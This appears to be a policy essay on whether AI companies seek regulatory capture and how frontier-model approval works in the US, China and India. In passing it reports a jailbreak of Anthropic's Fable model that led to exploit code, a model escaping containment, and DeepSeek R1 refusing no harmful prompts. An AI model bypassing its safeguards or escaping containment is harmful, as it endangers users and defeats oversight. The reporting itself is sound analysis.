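OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, one of which would have narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, its chief executive, Dario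 Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

This bill would have imposed a fixed cost on any newcomer that reached the frontier, so a company seeking an entry barrier had reason to support it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, possibly because they feared lawsuits more than they valued the barrier. Anthropic's request to limit the power to act before harm also fits poorly with the view that it has consistently supported licensing, because that power is the main thing a licence adds.

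A year later California was considering SB 53, a much milder bill that would require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed the bill before it passed, although it would have preferred a federal law. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the bill required relatively little of it. Amodei later wrote that the transparency rules and export controls his company had supported until then "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

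### Altman's change of position

Altman, who had called for licensing two years earlier, returned to the Senate in May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee. When its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and create a heavy-handed system of prior approval, Altman said it would be disastrous.

Cruz's question was loaded, and a person could consistently favour a light approval process and reject a heavy one. But Altman didn't use his answer to defend the licence he had once proposed. President Trump had also taken office between the two hearings, in January 2025. He wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so a call for licences would have annoyed the government and probably achieved nothing.

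OpenAI's change of position on licensing is hard to explain if the company wanted protection from competitors. Its rivals were stronger in 2025 than in 2023, so a barrier to entry should have become more attractive. One possible explanation is that some of those rivals were Chinese, and an American licence would have slowed OpenAI without slowing them.

### Election money

The companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. On the other side, in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

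Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Announced sums can therefore exceed what a group spends.

This spending is evidence against the simplest version of the capture objection. Andreessen's opposition to new rules is unsurprising, but Brockman also paid to fight regulation, even though he helps run the incumbent that licences would supposedly protect. The two sides also argued mainly about whether states should be free to regulate AI, and hardly at all about licences.

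Ordinary lobbying is harder to interpret. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but companies lobby on many subjects. In California, for example, Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting data centre construction.

### The companies' positions in the summer of 2026

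In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing as well as disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to cover risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

In July Demis Hassabis proposed his industry-run body modelled on FINRA. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Such a body could give large companies a say in who may compete with them, so this praise is better evidence that licensing protects incumbents than anything OpenAI did in Brussels or Sacramento. The body would also be more lenient than a government agency, which is another reason for a large company to like it.

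Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told President Trump by phone in the week of 17 August that he had concerns about a proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*. Trump had placed the call. One person briefed on it said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but wanted the people appointed to the body to share the president's light-touch approach. The sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian account of the same report.

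Zuckerberg's public position makes the story plausible. In an essay that month, he wrote that a policy delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. Meta could easily pay for compliance, so his opposition shows that size alone doesn't make a company want a regulator. It may matter more whether the company expects to be ahead when the rules take effect.

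OpenAI changed its position again in September, when it called for mandatory national rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said on 9 September that the rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". He added that "a serious public framework should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power". Both quotations come from amuseonx, an opinion newsletter, which also cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

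That bill, which relies on private verifiers, would not make developers wait for approval. OpenAI lobbied for parts of it in 2026, while Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was pressing for a stricter option closer to licensing, mandatory government review of the most advanced models. OpenAI's position was still a real change from 2024, when it opposed a California bill that also relied on outside auditors.

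Vice President JD Vance said on 14 September that it made him uneasy to hear frontier companies themselves asking for the rules. His suspicion is reasonable, but it would apply to any rules they requested, including a strict law they sincerely thought necessary.

### Anthropic's private draft

Anthropic's draft bill is the best evidence in the record because it shows what a company that publicly supports strong rules asked for in private. The draft would let only a judge suspend a model, and only for an imminent catastrophe. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that any federal override of state law should be "surgical" and, CNA reports, that states should keep full authority if Congress did not pass a strong law.

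Critics thought the draft fell well short of that bargain. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called it "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic's policy team of putting business interests ahead of safety. He suspected that the company wanted to override state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress, and he thought the bill might be no better than no bill. He had not yet read the full text when he wrote this.

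Charlie Bullock found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the government's powers to write further rules and to stop a model in an emergency. But he said a supporter of safety rules might sensibly limit those powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse them. He thought the draft was better on auditors, who would work at a company continuously and have firmer rights to information.

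The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models in June. A wish to avoid another such order would explain why Anthropic's draft requires a judge. This motive is selfish but unrelated to keeping out competitors.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied publicly to the critics. He said the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He said some members of Congress would not support any bill that left the states unconstrained, but Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the use of a court but agreed that the standard must not be so high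 that nobody ever meets it. He said the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law and probably needed another look.

Cimino compared the court procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary order before the other side has heard of the case, and that an AI law needs the same speed. Their positions are close, and a clause allowing such temporary orders would resolve much of the disagreement. Mowshowitz also objected that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the thresholds. That is true of the thresholds for suspending a model, but Cimino says the draft would require a company to report a model that breaks out of containment and reaches outside systems.

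Six weeks later Amodei published an essay with his five principles, which go much further than the draft. Before the essay appeared, Cimino had said that the company was working on ways to turn Amodei's ideas about pacing into policy, so the criticism may not have forced him to go further. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the essay's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

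### What policy experts saw

Most lobbying is private, so researchers have also interviewed people who work close to it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a congressional staffer, a former staffer, five academics or researchers, and members of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

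They asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in AI policy. The most common answers were:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The social or technical status of industry figures | 7 |
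| Influence through the media | 7 |

One example of agenda-setting was the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. Interviewees also mentioned companies' own safety policies, which can persuade officials that the industry is already careful and shape their idea of what a rule should look like. As an example of access, Microsoft hired the top aide to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and was then the only company with two representatives at the first of his AI forums.

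Most of the interviewees feared that company influence would lead to weak rules or none. Competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that companies were using regulation to keep rivals out. One said that building barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", which is close to Altman's defence in 2023. The other thought AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to care about protecting them. That reason is weaker now that the companies sell far more.

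A former congressional staffer said that large companies may ask the government to turn their existing practices into law, so that they spend little more while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with this account, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic's practices simply being good ones.

Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against using their work to claim that it had. The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewer showed people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The study left out current company staff, which avoided one kind of bias but excluded the people who know why companies lobby as they do. The interviews took place before votes on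 any of the American bills that companies fought over in 2024 and later.

A more recent study, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, also emphasises the industry's control of the public narrative. It recommends binding rules on contact between government and companies, an idea campaigners have used against the tobacco industry.

### The charge that Amodei wants a cartel

The strongest accusation of self-interest came in October 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that his proposals would let Anthropic, OpenAI and a few others restrain competition with the government's help. It points out that leading developers lose money because each must keep spending to match the others. If they all slowed down together, they could cut that spending without fear of falling behind. Outside evaluators would make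 sure nobody cheated, and cooperation with China would restrain the cheap Chinese models that compete with theirs.

AI developers could benefit from a rule that restrains all of them, even if it kept nobody out of the market. Suppose three developers each spend $5 billion a year only to stay level with the other two. A rule that stopped this spending would save them a total of $15 billion a year and leave their ranking unchanged. Customers would wait longer for better models.

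But a sincere plan to slow down a dangerous race would produce the same savings, so they don't reveal the motive. The plan's details are better evidence. A limit on the most capable models would give companies behind the frontier time to catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. Amodei also asked for only a narrow exemption from competition law, covering some conversations about safety. An exemption that let companies discuss prices or customers would be much more suspicious. The magazine wonders whether open-source models are the real target, but acknowledges that Amodei does not mention them.

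The article also claims that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic. It says that METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets part of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The article adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

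The article cites no documents for the funding or the contract, and it includes no reply from METR, Accenture or Anthropic. It does report METR's position that it takes no money from AI companies. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic in 2025, so even if the funding claim is right, the connection is through his former employer. That connection would matter most if METR were judging Anthropic, or judging a competitor more harshly than Anthropic. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself let the investigators in.

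The Accenture contract raises a more ordinary problem, which is that the company being examined pays the examiner. If the figures are right, Anthropic would pay $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could afford to lose the work, though the managers who run the contract might be less willing to lose it. Few newcomers could pay that much if the law required evaluation on that scale. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Having a public body assign the evaluators would deal with both the family connections and the payments.

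Amodei has answered the general charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also accepts that his strategy involves a tension, because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. An executive's account of his own motives is weak evidence, and Anthropic would lose less by future sacrifices if a law bound its competitors as well.

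### Three explanations

The record suggests three motives: protection from rivals, a preference for weak federal rules over strong state ones, and sincere concern about the technology.

| What happened | Protection from rivals | Weak federal rules | Sincere concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tries to soften the EU's AI Act, 2022 | Fits poorly | Fits a general wish for light rules | Fits poorly |
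| OpenAI asks Congress for a licence, 2023 | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047, 2024 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Altman rejects prior approval, 2025 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Anthropic backs SB 53, 2025 | Fits in part | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Zuckerberg opposes a national regulator, 2026 | Fits poorly | Fits, since he wanted light-touch appointees | Fits poorly |
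| OpenAI backs parts of the FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Fits in part | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic circulates its draft, 2026 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits in part |
| Amodei publishes his five principles, 2026 | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |

A preference for weak federal rules explains the most about the companies' lobbying, especially OpenAI's and Meta's. It doesn't explain Amodei's principles well, because they would let states go further than federal law. A desire for protection from rivals explains the least. The best evidence for it is Altman's testimony, Amodei's essay and the praise for an industry-run regulator, but in each case the company was supporting an idea that no legislature was about to enact. Sincere concern fits Anthropic better than the other companies, but Anthropic's private draft was weaker than its public statements. A company can also have several motives at once, and its executives,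 lobbyists and investors may want different things.

This record suggests that AI companies would be more likely to capture a licensing authority to weaken its scrutiny than to shut out competitors. Companies that have spent years softening binding rules would probably press the authority to approve their models quickly and ask few questions. They have shown less interest in using rules to exclude others, though that could change once a licence existed and they had adapted to it. The record does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture.

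Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is a better test of OpenAI's motives than anything so far. The July text would override state laws, which gave OpenAI a reason to support the bill because it dislikes state regulation. The revision would remove most of that benefit. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had still not agreed in early December on whether federal rules should override state ones. If OpenAI keeps lobbying for the bill without that benefit, its call for mandatory rules will be easier to believe. Anthropic faces a similar test over whether its revised draft includes the power to block a model, which Amodei has publicly asked for.

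## Approval systems already in use in China, India and the United States

China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. India asked for something similar in March 2024 and dropped it two weeks later. In June 2026 the United States improvised controls that had much the same effect on two companies. These cases show what officials do once they can stop a release, though none is the licence that Altman described to the Senate.

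### China's tests before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which almost any public chatbot could do. A company offering such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Although the procedure's official name means "filing", in practice a company must wait for the regulator to accept the file before it launches, and the regulator can refuse, so the procedure amounts to a licence to release. The measures exempt models that a developer doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so training and internal use need no approval.

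A national committee set out the assessment in a February 2024 standard, TC260-003, which lists 31 risks. Eight are political, such as inciting subversion or harming national unity, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include leaking trade secrets, invading privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer, or a firm it hires, writes banks of questions about these risks and tests the model on samples of them.

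| What the test checks | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers are acceptable | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether it refuses questions it should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics or history at all. Officials also ask the model their own questions.

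These pass marks make sense for offensive or politically unwelcome content, where a single bad answer does little damage, but they would be useless against a catastrophe, since a model that helped with one in 20 requests for a biological weapon could still pass. The standard mentions deception, self-replication and weapons as longer-term dangers that developers should watch for, but does not include them in the 31 risks. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it refused none of them. DeepSeek's chatbot was openly available in China at the time.

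China's approval process is slow. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the Cyberspace Administration cleared the first group of services. In 2024, an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed its first review without a clear explanation and that the process took months. Even so, the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Companies that build on a registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

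Newcomers also won approval. The group approved on 31 August 2023 included Baichuan, a start-up less than five months old, while the much larger Alibaba had to wait until September. The hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, and the regulator appears to have registered its chatbot in the spring of 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and published its weights.

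This is good evidence that requiring approval before release need not close a market, but weaker evidence about a frontier licence. The list contains only services that passed, so it can't show how many companies gave up, and Chinese start-ups did not have to compete at home with ChatGPT, which is unavailable there. A content test also costs less, because non-specialists can write 2,000 questions about forbidden subjects, whereas testing whether a model could help build a weapon takes specialists whom few authorities employ.

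### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or unreliable AI model, and to label such models as possibly unreliable. It gave companies 15 days to report on what they had done. The advisory came weeks before a general election, and a week after ministers criticised Google over its Gemini chatbot's answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

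The advisory did not define "under-tested", provide an application form or set a test to pass. Its legal basis was also doubtful, because the ministry relied on existing rules about platforms' responsibility for unlawful content, which give it no power to license software. Founders and investors protested at once. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. On 4 March the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the requirement was aimed at large platforms and would not apply to start-ups, although the advisory contained no such exemption.

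The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with a version that kept the labelling requirement but no longer required permission. The episode was too short to show how a licence affects a market, but it counts against the idea that officials never give up a power over market entry once they have claimed it. Start-ups could win quickly because the ministry had acted by letter and could withdraw the same way, whereas repealing a statute would have taken far longer.

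### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to design, among other things, a classified set of tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", so the threshold is secret and concerns only cyberattacks.

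The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The White House had rejected a May draft that allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

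Officials later relied on section 3(c) of the order when they denied running a licensing system. Under that provision, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it only prevents anyone from citing section 3 as the source of such a power. Section 5 preserves any authority that a department already has under another law, and the Commerce Department used one such authority ten days later.

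### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and gave no reasons.

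This was literally a licence requirement, although it covered only foreigners. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the legal basis. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence because it might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends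 these letters privately to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never issued one this broad.

For the first time, the department treated the model itself as a controlled item and remote use as an export. Earlier rules had covered weights or source code, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had concluded that a foreigner's use of software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the code. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

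The government withdrew Fable after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, reported a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the tests, every other model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government withdrew a product over something customers could get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

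Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable remained unavailable. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter on 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

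Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, quick notice of serious failures and a share of its computing power. A licensing authority might well have asked for the same things, but no law required them, and a competitor in the same position could not know whether they would be enough.

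### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. On 26 June it released a preview to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

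OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's case. No law stopped OpenAI from ignoring the request. But its executives had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market, and few of them can have thought that OpenAI could refuse without consequences.

The restriction ended as informally as it began. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI would release the model generally on 9 July, after technical tests and talks with officials. When journalists described this as clearance, a White House official objected that the administration had given no approval because none was necessary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is legally correct, but it also means that OpenAI would have had no decision to appeal if officials had said no.

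The wait from preview to general release was 13 days, far shorter than the review periods for drugs or reactors. The American system of June 2026 was lenient if measured by delay alone. Its main drawback was that neither company knew what would satisfy the government or how long that would take.

### Was this a licensing system?

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, described the result as an informal licensing regime. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) explains it using the example of an imaginary country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, whose officials boast that they license nothing. When a company announces a powerful and risky drug, the government offers voluntary safety reviews. The company skips the review, a few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without making clear whether it wants the side effect fixed or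 an apology. Within weeks, the country goes from hardly any control to a system stricter than most experts would defend.

The story fits the facts loosely. When Anthropic released Fable, the executive order was a week old and the departments still had nearly two months to design the voluntary framework, so there was no finished programme to skip. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had tested the safeguards with the government and others for thousands of hours before launch. Ball wrote within days of the order and admits that much of what happened was unclear to him. The Free Press reports that he announced around the same time that he was joining OpenAI. That gives him a stake in the rules, though OpenAI had reasons both to like and to dislike what had happened.

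Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) also argues that the United States was still operating "essentially a licensing regime" after the controls had ended. The best support for this came from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, who testified to a House committee in July. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway (S&P Global, 2026). A review backed by that threat is not fully voluntary.

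Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the order against Anthropic. Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but he said that is-informed letters don't need to. He denied that the decision had rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, which The Wall Street Journal had reported, and said it came from an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that the same centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't check them because no evaluation has been published.

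A year earlier, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) had described this way of governing in *Presidential Regulation*. A president imposes new economic rules directly, without Congress or the usual agency procedures. Their examples include President Biden's requirements for AI developers, so the practice is not limited to one party. They expect it to spread because Congress is deadlocked, courts have become harder on ordinary agency rules, and judges still defer to presidents on national security. They call the result "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or normal rulemaking.

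Ramzanali and Lenhart applied the term to the June restrictions, and it fits the request to OpenAI better than the order to Anthropic. Lutnick issued that order under a power that Congress had given his department. The order was hard to challenge because the export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to take federal agencies to court. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with its own statute, and they think such a law would have to fix the problems left by the improvised controls.

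On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, and a company that breaks it can keep releasing models.

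### Discretion and free speech

The Cato Institute objects that these arrangements place growing duties on companies and hardly any on the government. There is no published threshold for when a company has failed to cooperate, and no single agency is responsible for deciding. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, and that it has many other tools. Cato calls this jawboning, which means using threats to get companies to accept what the law does not require.

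Cato goes too far in claiming that a company cannot go to court. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. But the suit had to get around the exemption from ordinary review, and few federal cases reach a judgment within the 18 days that the order lasted.

Cato's other objection concerns speech. People use models to write, argue and find things out, and an official who can block a model for any reason can block it for the opinions in its output. Cato imagines a president punishing a company whose model he considers "too woke" or a source of misinformation. The fear has some basis. The Federal Trade Commission has said it may treat ideological bias in a model as a deceptive practice, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The Electronic Frontier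 Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, argues that the Pentagon did so to punish the company for refusing to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. A court suspended those sanctions. EFF sees the export controls as a further attack on the same company, though the limits on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that officials were also worried about cyberattacks in general.

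American courts have ruled on licences for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state board to require advance approval of films only under strict conditions. The board had to decide within a short fixed time, and to ban a film, it had to go to court promptly and prove its case there. In a 1999 case closer to AI, a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a larger panel could decide.

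Neither case settles how a court would treat an AI licence. A judge might reasonably treat a model that writes working attack code differently from a film. The free-speech objection is much stronger against a test of a model's political output than against a test of whether it can hack into a power station. China's system tests political output, and nothing in the June letters would have prevented an American official from applying the same kind of test without announcing it.

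### Two conclusions from the same events

Opponents of licensing conclude that officials will abuse any power to stop a release. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes Adam Thierer of R Street and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who argue that even people who disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy should not celebrate the order, which they call "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem". Thierer and Chilson expect companies to hold back new models because they can't tell when the government will act. On this view, a permanent authority would have the same temptations and more staff. Congress should therefore take powers away from the executive, and an AI licence would give it more.

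Supporters of a statute answer that the government stopped a model without an AI licensing law, so refusing to pass one leaves officials with that power and no rules for using it. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays a Politico report that executives who had paid for Trump's deregulation campaign now wanted a formal framework. A letter that four House members, two from each party, sent to Lutnick on 18 June shows what a framework would have to contain. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) contains 12 questions, including what evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same thing, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what would end the restriction. Jay Obernolte, one of the signatories, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

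The second conclusion seems better, with a large qualification. The export control law is also a statute with procedures. The members' letter points out that it requires departments to consult each other and the government to give public notice before adding an emerging technology to the control list. Lutnick instead used an interim power and a private letter. A new AI law with written reasons, deadlines and appeals could fail in the same way if officials kept a faster route alongside it. To be safer than what exists, the law would have to make its own procedure the only way to stop a model on safety grounds, as two of the drafts before Congress would. It would also have to let a judge suspend a bad order within days, since a six-month appeal would have been worthless to Anthropic in June.

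Courts may also defer to a president who invokes national security, and the evidence may be secret. The four members offered to hear it in a classified meeting, and a court could do the same, but competitors and the public would still have to trust the result without seeing the evidence.

A well-made procedure of this kind need not be a licence. The problems in June all concerned how the government stopped a model. A law could fix them by giving officials a narrow emergency power, with stated reasons, a time limit and an appeal, while leaving developers free to release models without approval. The events are a good argument for legislation, but whether every frontier model should need approval before release is a separate question. The most useful evidence here on that question comes from China, where hundreds of services and several strong newcomers passed through a mandatory approval process.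 However, that process tested for almost none of the dangers that an American licence would be meant to catch.

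## How many developers a licence would reach and what it would cost

An American licence for frontier developers would probably reach fewer than ten American companies, whereas China's internet regulator has registered hundreds of chatbots. Most start-ups would never have to apply. Compliance also looks cheap compared with training a frontier model. Qualified examiners and time are scarcer than money, and a shortage of either at the licensing authority would hurt a newcomer more than an incumbent.

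Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

### Three thresholds applied to the companies of 2026

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier starts at 10^26 training operations, which would cost roughly $140 million in chip rental. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2024, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, at around $2 an hour. Newer chips reduce the cost, while staff and failed experiments add to it.

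Most leading developers no longer publish how much computing power they use, so the lists below rely on outside estimates and on what is known about each company's finances.

| Threshold | Very likely inside | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, the largest Chinese developers |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework: 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral, the largest Chinese developers |
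| FRONTIER Act's top tier: 10^26 operations, over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, the largest Chinese developers |

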